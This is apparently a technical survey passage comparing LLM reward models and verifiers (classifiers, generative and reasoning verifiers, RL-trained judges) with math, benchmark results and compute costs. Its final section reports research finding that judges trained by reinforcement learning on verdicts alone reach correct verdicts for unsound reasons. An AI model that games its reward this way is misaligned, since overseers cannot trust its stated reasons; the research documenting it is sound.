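The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers to the same prompt. The implicit reward would rank answers exactly as a generative classifier would if the policy had learned the distribution of correct answers and the reference model were the distribution of all answers. But DPO trains the policy to predict which of two answers people prefer, not to match that distribution, so by Minka's argument the result is a discriminative model. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when they used DPO-trained policies as verifiers, the policy's log probability alone worked better as a score than the log ratio, even though Bayes' rule gives the ratio as the score.

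The table places each judge under the three meanings.

| Judge | Predicts a label from a finished answer | Loss contrasts good and bad answers | Has a scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implicit reward model | Only in training; the score is a change in the answer's probability | Yes | No |
| Direct verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning verifier | Yes, after writing a check | Yes for the verdict; for the check, it depends on the method | No |
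| Prompted judge | Yes | No training to judge | No |

In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the direct verifier generalized like the classifier and unlike the implicit reward model. Only the first column of properties groups the three this way.

### A Yes/No verdict is a logistic regression

The similarity between a direct verifier and a classifier goes further than the table. Let $h$ be the hidden state after the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The logit of "Yes" is $\langle U_{\text{Yes}},h\rangle$ and the logit of "No" is $\langle U_{\text{No}},h\rangle$, where $U_{\text{Yes}}$ and $U_{\text{No}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. If only these two words count, the probability of "Yes" is

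$$\frac{e^{\langle U_{\text{Yes}},h\rangle}}{e^{\langle U_{\text{Yes}},h\rangle}+e^{\langle U_{\text{No}},h\rangle}}=\sigma\big(\langle U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}},\,h\rangle\big)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator on the left by the numerator gives the right-hand side. This is a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the sigmoid function. The classifier reward model has the same formula, with weights $u=U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$. A direct verifier therefore already contains a scoring layer, formed from the "Yes" and "No" rows of a matrix that has one row per token.

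With logits of 2.1 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No", their difference is 1.7 and the probability of "Yes" is $\sigma(1.7)\approx0.85$. Logits of 12.1 and 10.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

In practice, the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. If a share $m$ of the probability goes to other tokens, then

$$\pi(\text{Yes})=(1-m)\,\sigma\big(\langle U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}},\,h\rangle\big)$$

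With $m=0.01$, the score falls from 0.846 to 0.837. This would be harmless if $m$ were the same for every solution, but it can vary. A second solution with a logit difference of only 1.66 and nothing on other tokens would score 0.840 and so overtake the first. Dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" restores the order that the logits give. Training also shrinks the problem. The loss on a correct solution is

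$$-\log\pi(\text{Yes})=-\log\sigma\big(\langle U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}},h\rangle\big)-\log(1-m)$$

which in the example is 0.168 + 0.010. The second term falls to zero as the model stops putting probability on words that are not verdicts.

The training steps also match, as the formulas of Razin and colleagues implied. If $m$ is zero and the hidden states stay fixed, a step moves $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ in the same direction as it would move a cross-entropy classifier's weights, but twice as far, because it changes the two rows by equal and opposite amounts.

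### What still separates a direct verifier from a classifier

If the two are alike, the differences researchers have measured between them must come from something other than the form of the score.

One candidate is the scoring layer's initial weights. Developers usually give a new scoring layer random weights, so its scores carry no information before training. The verifier's weights, $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$, come from pretraining, which has already fitted them to contexts where people write "Yes" or "No". Before fine-tuning, the verifier is therefore a prompted judge, and its verdicts may already be fairly good. A random layer can also make the first training steps push the hidden states in arbitrary directions, which may damage features that would have helped on unfamiliar answers. Training a classifier whose scoring layer starts at $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ would isolate the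 effect of the initial weights.

Another difference is that the verifier's prompt includes a question about whether the solution is correct. A classifier usually takes its score from the hidden state at the end of the solution, which pretraining has shaped to predict the next text. The verifier's hidden state comes after the question, so the network can use the question when it processes the solution. This difference would disappear if developers added the same question to the classifier's input.

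The loss can differ too. Zhang and colleagues' verifiers learn from one solution at a time, whereas a Bradley–Terry classifier learns from pairs. Suppose 90% of the training solutions to an easy problem are correct. A verifier that gives all of them a score of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5, even though it has learned only that the problem is easy and cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Learning this does not reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.69 whenever both solutions in a pair get the same score. But a verifier trained on single solutions can give every solution a low score, which a user needs if all of them are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' classifier had the same cross-entropy loss as their direct verifier, so this difference does not affect their comparison.

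The direct verifier of Wang and colleagues differs from a Bradley–Terry classifier in another way. It reads two answers together and writes "A" or "B". In the same notation, the two models compute the probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ as

$$\sigma\big(\langle U_{\text{A}}-U_{\text{B}},\,h_{x,y_1,y_2}\rangle\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\big(\langle u,\,h_{x,y_1}-h_{x,y_2}\rangle\big)$$

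The classifier and the pairwise verifier are both logistic regressions. The classifier computes each answer's hidden state from that answer alone, so its preferences always form a consistent ranking. The pairwise verifier processes both answers together, so it can compare two solutions to Tim's cable problem to find where they diverge, but it may prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$.

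A pairwise verifier doesn't score single answers. Wang and colleagues get a score by having the language model write a reference answer, comparing the new answer with it in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities that the new answer is better. *RRC* attributes the small benefit of generative reward models in reinforcement learning to the fact that they are trained to compare answers, while reinforcement learning requires a score for each one.

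### How labels reach a verifier that writes reasons

A reasoning verifier ends with the same logistic regression, but the hidden state now also depends on the check that it has written. If $v$ is the check and $z$ the correct verdict, training on one example reduces

$$-\log\pi(v\mid x,y)-\log\pi(z\mid x,y,v)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating text, and the second is the classifier's loss. The first is much larger. If a check has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, 200 of the 201 predictions concern the wording of the check. The label "correct" or "incorrect" does not appear in those 200 predictions and affects them only through the choice of which checks to train on, because developers discard checks that end in the wrong verdict.

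Reinforcement learning uses the label as a reward instead. The model writes a check and a verdict $w$, and receives $R=1$ if the verdict matches the label and $R=0$ otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(v,w\mid x,y)\big]$$

Checks with a wrong verdict contribute nothing, so the first step of reinforcement learning moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on its own successful checks. Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning then keeps drawing new checks as the model changes, and it usually subtracts an average reward from each check's reward.

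Suppose a model writes eight checks of Tim's wrong solution, and three correctly end in "No". Filtering keeps only those three. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward of 3/8 gives each of the three a weight of +5/8 and each of the others −3/8, so it also makes the unsuccessful checks less likely. Mahan and colleagues' DPO-trained verifier learned from a similar contrast and did better than the one fine-tuned only on successful rationales. A loss that contrasts good and bad examples thus seems to matter for reasoning verifiers, but the examples are the verifier's own checks.

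A reasoning verifier is therefore a policy in the full sense, although its task is to judge answers rather than write them. It produces text, and developers can train it to make rewarded text more likely. However, both fine-tuning on filtered checks and reinforcement learning treat a check that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason the same as a sound one. Zhang and colleagues used only fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work.

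### Generative classifiers in the older sense

Despite its name, a generative verifier is discriminative in Ng and Jordan's terms, because it predicts a label from an input. A generative classifier would instead compute how probable the solution is given the problem and the label "correct", then do the same with "incorrect" and compare. If Tim's wrong solution had a log probability of −40 after "correct" and −38.5 after "incorrect", and the two labels were equally common, the classifier would assign a probability of $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$ to the solution being incorrect.

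There is some evidence that such classifiers generalize well. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested them on five standard datasets, four of images and one of text. In each dataset, some feature usually accompanies the label but is not the reason for it. In one collection of portraits, for example, almost no men are blond, so a model trained to recognize blond hair can do well on average by recognizing women. Accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst, such as blond men, shows whether it relies on such a shortcut.

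The generative classifiers had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for a standard discriminative classifier. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, they scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for the discriminative classifier. Li and colleagues argue that once a discriminative classifier can predict most labels from a shortcut, its loss on those examples is near zero and it learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it continues to learn from every example. Measurements of the gradients during training fit this explanation.

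Li and colleagues' text experiment is the most relevant to verifiers. They trained the same small language model from scratch, in three ways, to recognize toxic online comments.

| What the model learns to predict | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The label, after reading the comment | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The comment, after reading the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

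In the last two rows, the model predicts every token of the same material, and only the position of the label differs. Moving the label to the front raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Learning to predict the text *before* the label brought no improvement. So next-token prediction on the input is not enough to prevent shortcuts, at least in a small model without pretraining. A generative verifier puts its verdict after the answer, as in the first two rows, so Li and colleagues' results can't explain why it generalizes.

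However, the generative classifier was 12 points less accurate on average, and another discriminative model, with a standard text-classification architecture, reached 53.3% on the worst group, narrowing the gap there to 8 points. In a simulation, the generative method ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples when the genuine feature was very reliable. When Li and colleagues made that feature noisier, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Judging solutions may resemble the noisier case. In Tim's wrong solution, a single price reveals the mistake, and a generative classifier would have to detect that price's effect among small differences in the probabilities of all the other words.

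### Training one model to solve and to judge

A verifier that keeps its output layer can still write answers, and Zhang and colleagues took advantage of this. By default, they trained their verifiers on judging and solving together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

Both terms are next-token losses. In the first, the model reads a problem and a solution and predicts the verdict; a reasoning verifier writes out a check first. In the second, the model reads only the problem and predicts a correct solution. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for grade-school mathematics and 1/3 for the string-manipulation tasks.

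Verifiers trained with the second term, which teaches them to solve problems, selected better solutions than verifiers trained only to judge. This held on every task, with and without written checks, and is evidence against the idea that learning to generate makes a model a worse judge. But when Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, intermediate values worked best, and a large weight on solutions made the model a worse verifier. That could happen because the two tasks compete for the same parameters and training steps, so it is only weak evidence of a deeper conflict between generating and judging.

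Adding written checks to the training data also made the model a better solver than training on correct solutions alone. The gain was larger on the string tasks, where a program had written error-free checks, than on grade-school mathematics, where Gemini had written them. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. A model can improve on this measure by varying its attempts more, without getting a larger share of them right.

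The solving term resembles half of a generative classifier. It teaches the model the probability of a solution given the problem and the label "correct", but no term does the same for "incorrect", and the score doesn't use this probability. The solving term may help because Zhang and colleagues used only correct solutions for it, whereas Li and colleagues' text loss contained no information about labels and didn't help. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' GRAM also benefited from learning to write answers that carried no preference labels. However, their models had extensive pretraining, and Li and colleagues' model had none.

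An implicit reward model uses an answer's probability both to generate the answer and to score it. A jointly trained verifier uses the same parameters for both tasks but scores a solution by the probability of "Yes", so it can give a high score to a solution it is unlikely to write. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the idea that learning to generate makes a model a worse judge, but they are compatible with the idea that scoring an answer by its own probability does.

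### Judges that cannot solve the problem

If a judge is really a policy, it should judge most accurately on problems it can solve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 15 language models solved problems and judged solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all used as prompted judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and its success rate was the measure of its solving ability. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15. Its judging accuracy was the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected.

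Overall, better solvers were better judges, and in mathematics and general knowledge the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed with the difficulty of the problem, which Zhou and colleagues defined as the average success rate of all the models:

- **Medium problems**, with success rates of 40 to 50%, showed the clearest link. The correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9.
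- **Hard problems**, with success rates of 10 to 30%, showed little. In mathematics, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. In the other two subjects, better solvers were hardly better judges.
- **Easy problems**, with success rates of 80 to 90%, had a threshold. Once a model could solve about 90% of them, small further gains in solving went with large gains in judging.

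Large models tend to be better at both solving and judging, so a correlation across models of such different sizes does not prove that judging depends on solving. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were given, so a judge's own mistake could lead it to reject a correct solution. Another language model read the judges' reasoning and found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This is more direct evidence that some judging depends on solving, but it does not explain most of the wrongful rejections.

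Whether a judge detected a wrong solution depended less on the problem than on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Weak models' solutions tend to contain contradictions or other visible errors, which a judge can notice without knowing the right answer. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of the solution usually follows consistently from it, as in Tim's cable problem. To catch the mistake in that problem, a judge needs to find the correct price itself, or at least check the step where the price appears.

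Training can weaken the link between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions. Zhang and colleagues' trained reasoning verifiers, built from Gemma models, judged grade-school solutions better than a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro did, although Gemini was the more capable model. Both averaged over the same number of checks. Razin and colleagues' models are a more extreme case, since they recognized Hamiltonian cycles without ever producing one. A short, reliable procedure can check a proposed cycle, so a judge doesn't need to solve the problem first. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests that a judge without such a procedure often tries to solve the problem itself, and is then limited by the abilities of the policy it was built from.

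### Which version of the hypothesis survives

Direct generative verifiers generalize without a dedicated scoring layer, which contradicts the claim that reward models generalize because of one. This result is unsurprising if two rows of the output matrix can perform the same function as that layer.

Generative verifiers are consistent with the claim that a model has to learn from a contrast between good and bad answers to generalize, since direct verifiers learn from this contrast. Implicit reward models show that the contrast is not sufficient. To find out whether it is necessary, we have to look at prompted judges, which have had no such training.

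The oldest version of the explanation is the one still consistent with generative verifiers. In this version, a model benefits from reading a finished answer and predicting a label for it, which classifiers and direct verifiers both do. The explanations of Swamy and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues both fit this version, so the success of generative verifiers gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Nor does it show that predicting labels is the best approach. Showing that would require a comparison with a generative classifier, which reads the label first and scores the answer's probability, trained from the same language model on the same answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier may well resist shortcuts, but Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that it would do worse when the wording changes, because its score would again be a sum over the answer's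 own tokens.

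## How much of the gain comes from reasoning before the verdict

Direct verifiers generalize about as well as classifiers or somewhat better, but some of the largest leads over classifiers come from verifiers that write out a check first. These reasoning verifiers express the verdict in words instead of as a number, and they also compute far more before reaching it. A classifier passes a solution through the network once, while a verifier that writes a 500-token check makes about 500 further passes, each of which can use the text written so far. When a reasoning verifier beats a classifier, either difference could be the cause.

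Crossing the two differences gives four designs.

| | Verdict at once | Verdict after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Direct verifier | Reasoning verifier |
| As a number from a scoring layer | Classifier | Scoring layer that reads the reasoning |

Comparing judges within a row isolates the effect of reasoning, and comparing them within a column isolates the effect of output form. Most early studies emphasized the comparison between a classifier and a reasoning verifier, which differ in both respects, so that comparison can't separate the two effects.

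### Training the reasoning by reinforcement learning

Since 2025, developers have often trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical two-stage procedure. First, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet sees two answers and the known preference, and writes reasoning to justify that preference. The judge learns to imitate about 8,700 of these texts. Mahan and colleagues had found that a judge trained on explanations of a known choice did well on familiar pairs and badly on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues also warn that imitation alone tends to overfit to patterns in the training data, so they add a second stage of reinforcement learning.

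In the second stage, they treat the judge as a policy and reward its verdicts. A judgment earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it names the preferred answer and −1 if it does not, and the usual penalty keeps the judge close to what it was before this stage. The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of judgments of the same pair and compares them with one another. Judgment $i$ gets the advantage

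$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

which is its weight in the update. The division by the standard deviation is the only addition to subtracting the average reward. In the earlier example of eight checks, three of them right, it turns the weights of +5/8 and −3/8 into +1.29 and −0.77. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because the division removes the scale. If all eight judgments are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair teaches the judge nothing.

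Under RM-R1's prompt, the judge first classifies the task. For open-ended chat, it writes weighted criteria and compares the answers against them. For mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors, so for Tim's cable problem it would work out a saving of 34 dollars before checking the two solutions. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, also rewarded correct verdicts and report that their judges learned much the same habits: setting out criteria, writing a reference answer for comparison, and rechecking correctness. Such a judge relies heavily on its ability to solve problems, which fits the link Zhou and colleagues found between solving and judging.

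Reinforcement learning improved scores only slightly in the one before-and-after comparison that Chen and colleagues list. After fine-tuning on filtered judgments, DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.5% on the RewardBench benchmark and 67.0% on another, RMB. With reinforcement learning, it scored 86.0% and 69.0%.

The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best classifier, which had 70 billion. All of that lead comes from RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with small differences in content and misleading differences in style. RM-R1 scored 83.9% there and the classifier 70.9%. The classifier led on RewardBench, 95.1% to 90.9%, and the two were nearly level on RMB. They had different base models and training data, so the comparison can't establish that reasoning caused the lead on RM-Bench.

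### The same weights with and without reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built one judge that can do both. It reads a prompt and two answers. In fast mode, its first token is the verdict, "A" or "B". To start slow mode, the researchers append the word "tie" to the prompt, and the judge then reasons before choosing. They trained the fast mode first, on 20,000 preference pairs, with the loss

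$$-\log\sigma\big(\pi(z^*)-\pi(\bar z)\big)-\log\big(\pi(\text{A})+\pi(\text{B})\big)$$

where $z^*$ is the letter of the better answer and $\bar z$ the other letter. The first term rewards a contrast between the two letters. The second is the familiar penalty for putting probability on words that are not verdicts. They then trained the slow mode with GRPO. The table gives accuracies in percent, including JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

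| Model and mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fast only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, slow only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fast only | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, slow only | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |

For each model, the two modes share all their weights and use the same two letters for the verdict, so reasoning accounts for the whole difference between them, which is 6.6 points for the larger model and 4.6 for the smaller one. Reinforcement learning did give extra training to the slow mode alone, but it changed none of the fast mode's scores by more than 0.7 points. What the judge learned about reasoning did not carry over to its immediate verdicts, so the benefit seems to require writing out the reasoning before each verdict.

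Training the judge to choose immediately also improved its reasoning. When Wu and colleagues skipped this first stage and trained the larger model's slow mode by reinforcement learning alone, its score fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, it did no better than a judge trained only to answer immediately. Without the first stage, the smaller model fell from 69.4% to 55.1% on JudgeBench, often because it never reached a verdict. So training on a plain contrast between good and bad answers still helped a judge that reasons, and we can't credit reinforcement learning with all of the slow mode's lead over an ordinary classifier.

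Reasoning also makes some correct verdicts wrong. Of the 700 pairs in JudgeBench, the larger model's slow mode corrected 180 of the fast mode's mistakes but got 127 pairs wrong that the fast mode had right. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the judge samples its reasoning and a second attempt might reach a different verdict. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge overthinks some cases.

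A classifier trained on far more data can nearly match a judge that reasons before its verdict. Skywork-Reward-V2, a classifier built from Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 20 million preference annotations, a thousand times as many pairs as the fast-slow judge. In Wu and colleagues' comparison it averaged 83.2%, one point below the judge's slow mode. It scored higher than the slow mode on RewardBench and JudgeBench but 5.6 points lower on RM-Bench. The training sets also differ in quality, but the result suggests that much of the gain from reasoning when training data is limited can also come from using more data.

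### A scoring layer that reads the reasoning

The fast-slow comparison covers only judges that give their verdict in words. To find out whether a judge that reasons gains anything from giving its verdict in words, researchers need the fourth design, in which the model writes its reasoning and a scoring layer turns it into a number.

Critique-out-Loud (Ankner and colleagues, 2024) was an early reward model that wrote a critique before scoring an answer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as learning to imitate a stronger model's critiques while also learning to score answers from preference data. Because the critiques were fixed in advance, the scoring layer was trained on texts that increasingly differed from what the model itself would write. The training also did nothing to make the critiques more useful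 for scoring.

Lee, Bai and colleagues remove both problems in their own system, LatentRM. One copy of a language model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, then writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a mark out of ten. A second copy, with a scoring layer in place of its output layer, reads all of this and computes each answer's score from the hidden state just before the written mark. Suppose there are two answers and $z$ is the reasoning. The scoring copy learns by the Bradley–Terry loss, and the writing copy learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

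$$R(z)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)$$

Training therefore rewards reasoning that helps the scoring layer rank the answers. Suppose one reasoning text leads to a margin of 0.2 for the better answer and another to a margin of 2. A reward for correct verdicts would be the same for both. Here the first text's reward is −0.60 and the second's is −0.13, which become −0.24 and +0.24 after their average is subtracted.

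They trained this system and three others from Qwen3-4B on the same 43,000 prompts, each with two to eight answers. One column of the table gives Kendall's τ on familiar data. For answers without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The other two columns give percent accuracy on unfamiliar data. PPE Correctness consists of hard prompts whose answers can be checked.

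| Judge | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without reasoning | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning with written marks | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning, then a scoring layer | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The researchers rewarded the reasoning of the judges in the second and third rows by the rank correlation of the written marks, and these two judges differ mainly in how the researchers read off the score. Adding reasoning to a scoring layer raised accuracy by 6.0 points on RM-Bench and 6.1 on PPE Correctness, close to the 6.6-point gain for the larger fast-slow judge. Replacing written marks with a scoring layer made almost no difference on RM-Bench, but it added 7.9 points on PPE Correctness and helped a great deal on familiar data.

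On RM-Bench, the advantage over a plain classifier comes from the reasoning, and a written score does no better than a scalar output. On PPE Correctness, the written score did worse. Written scores have one decimal place, so two answers can tie, and a single written score discards the probabilities of all other possible scores. Averaging over those probabilities, as Wang, Zhang and Choi did, might recover part of the loss, so the result need not mean that a language model's output layer is a poor place to read a score. Training may also have contributed, since the same model scored 67.2% on PPE Correctness before any training to judge.

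The six points are probably an upper estimate of the effect of reasoning. The plain classifier scored each answer by itself, while the other judges received all the candidates together and could compare them. Lee, Bai and colleagues also ran each method only once. There was no gain on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, where the plain classifier did best, with 64.1% against 55.4% for LatentRM.

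When the written marks put the best and worst answers in the wrong order, LatentRM's scoring layer often still ranked them correctly, and it did so more often than the scoring layer in the third row. The evaluation evidently contained useful evidence that its final mark did not reflect.

### What a written check costs

A judge that reasons also uses much more computing power. Suppose a policy writes 32 solutions of 300 tokens to one problem. A classifier reads them in 32 passes, or 9,600 tokens altogether. A reasoning verifier that writes 32 rationales of 500 tokens for each solution, and averages the verdicts as Zhang and colleagues did, writes

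$$32\times32\times500=512{,}000\text{ tokens}$$

and reads the 9,600 as well. At equal model size, it processes about 54 times as many tokens. It also has to write each rationale one token after another, while the classifier reads all the tokens of a solution in parallel. For the same 512,000 tokens, the policy could have written about 1,700 further solutions. With one rationale per solution the verifier writes 16,000 tokens, still more than the policy wrote in the first place.

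Generating more solutions helps because a user can pick the most common final answer without a verifier. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Singhi and colleagues in which generative verification needed up to eight times as much compute as this vote to match its performance. With 128 times as much compute, it did only slightly better than the vote.

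Montgomery and colleagues ran their own comparison of a classifier and a generative verifier on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The classifier had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The generative verifier was Heimdall, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used $2.0\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations to write 32 solutions. Scoring them with the classifier took $4.1\times10^{14}$ operations, and checking each one once with Heimdall took $3.1\times10^{16}$. On one graphics processor, the classifier scored the 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds, and Heimdall took 57 minutes to check them all twice.

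The classifier was not good enough by itself. Best-of-32 with its scores solved 60.8% of the problems, while the most common answer was right for 66.6%. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two signals. They grouped the solutions by final answer $a$, with $n_a$ solutions in each group, and chose the answer with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the group's average score, $N$ the number of solutions and $\alpha=0.5$. In an invented case with 32 solutions, a wrong answer appears once with a score of 0.99 and the right answer appears 12 times with an average of 0.8. The penalties are 0.87 and 0.13, so the right answer wins by 0.67 to 0.12, whereas best-of-32 would have returned the wrong one. This method solved 69.1% of the problems.

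They gave Heimdall the same help from the vote and compared the two at equal total compute, including the compute used to write the solutions. With two checks per solution, Heimdall's best setting, the classifier was ahead at every budget below $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations, or 22.5 minutes. It led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. Above the threshold, further solutions added little, and Heimdall's better judgment of them mattered more.

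Heimdall is much larger than the classifier, so the comparison overstates how much of the extra computation comes from reasoning. Heimdall used about 76 times as many operations, but it has 21 times as many parameters and so needs roughly 21 times as many operations per token. It would have used only three or four times as many operations as a classifier of its own size, though that classifier would still have been far quicker because it generates no text. The result is useful for choosing a verifier on a fixed budget, but it does not show that judging without reasoning is as accurate, and it was less accurate above the threshold.

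### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

If most verdicts are easy, a judge can save compute by reasoning only about the hard ones. Wu and colleagues have their judge answer in fast mode first and measure its confidence in two ways. One is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43 give a confidence of 0.12. The other falls when the judge puts noticeable probability on tokens that are not verdicts. If both measures are below their averages for correctly judged training pairs, the judge then reasons about the pair.

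The larger model then scored 84.3% on average, within a tenth of a point of its score with constant reasoning, and wrote 22.5% fewer tokens. It wrote 39.1% fewer on RewardBench but only 6.2% fewer on the harder JudgeBench. It accepted its immediate verdict on 39% of all pairs, and fewer than 4% of those verdicts were wrong. An immediate verdict took about a tenth of a second, and a verdict after reasoning took 27 seconds.

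Choosing better between the two modes could in principle also improve accuracy. On JudgeBench, at least one mode was right on 90.3% of the pairs, while the combined judge scored 73.0%. The 90.3% ceiling overstates the room for improvement, because at least one of two judges guessing independently would be right 75% of the time.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use agreement instead of confidence to decide when a model should reason at length. The model makes five quick attempts at a problem and reasons at length only if fewer than four agree. Reasoning at length on every problem lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 75.2% and raised compute by about half. This is weaker evidence about judges, because the model was solving mathematics problems, not judging answers. In the fast-slow judge, reasoning every time wasted compute but did no harm on average.

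### Copying the verdicts into a small classifier

Another way to save compute is to judge solutions carefully once and train a small classifier to reproduce the results. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and prompted judges with up to 72 billion parameters each. It estimates how reliable each one is, mostly from how often they agree, and computes the probability that a solution is correct. The researchers then trained a classifier with 400 million parameters to predict that probability from the question and the solution.

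On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver chose a correct answer from 100 candidates for 72.1% of the questions, while the most common answer was correct for 47.4%. The small classifier kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut compute per question by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations).

This result is limited evidence about what reasoning contributes, because Weaver's members include many classifiers, so the small model did not learn only from reasoning verifiers. It was also trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%, with solutions from the same policy throughout. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the test covered about 40 if the researchers split the data by question. A small classifier can evidently reproduce the verdicts of much larger judges on one kind of question, but the experiment did not test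 whether it would match their accuracy in an unfamiliar subject, which is what matters for generalization. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since the fast-slow judge's immediate verdicts did not improve when its reasoning did, although they were not trained to copy the slow ones.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges trained only on their verdicts may be right for poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges' reasons match those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had the judge list its own reasons, and used another language model to match the two lists one to one. Their score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also listed.

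In one example, the task is to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer because the first leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, though they noted that the second omits a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name and found three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini praised the emojis and clear labels and found none. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4.

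Reinforcement learning on verdicts made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on general tasks and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, with more credit for putting the important ones first. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on general tasks. Accuracy also improved. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge's verdicts then stopped following from them.

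The improvement in accuracy is hard to explain if rationales help only by adding computation, since both versions wrote out their reasons before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues' finding that better training rationales make better verifiers also suggests that the content of a rationale matters. But the improvement in accuracy does not prove that sound reasons cause better verdicts, because the human explanations also gave the judge more information about each pair than a label does.

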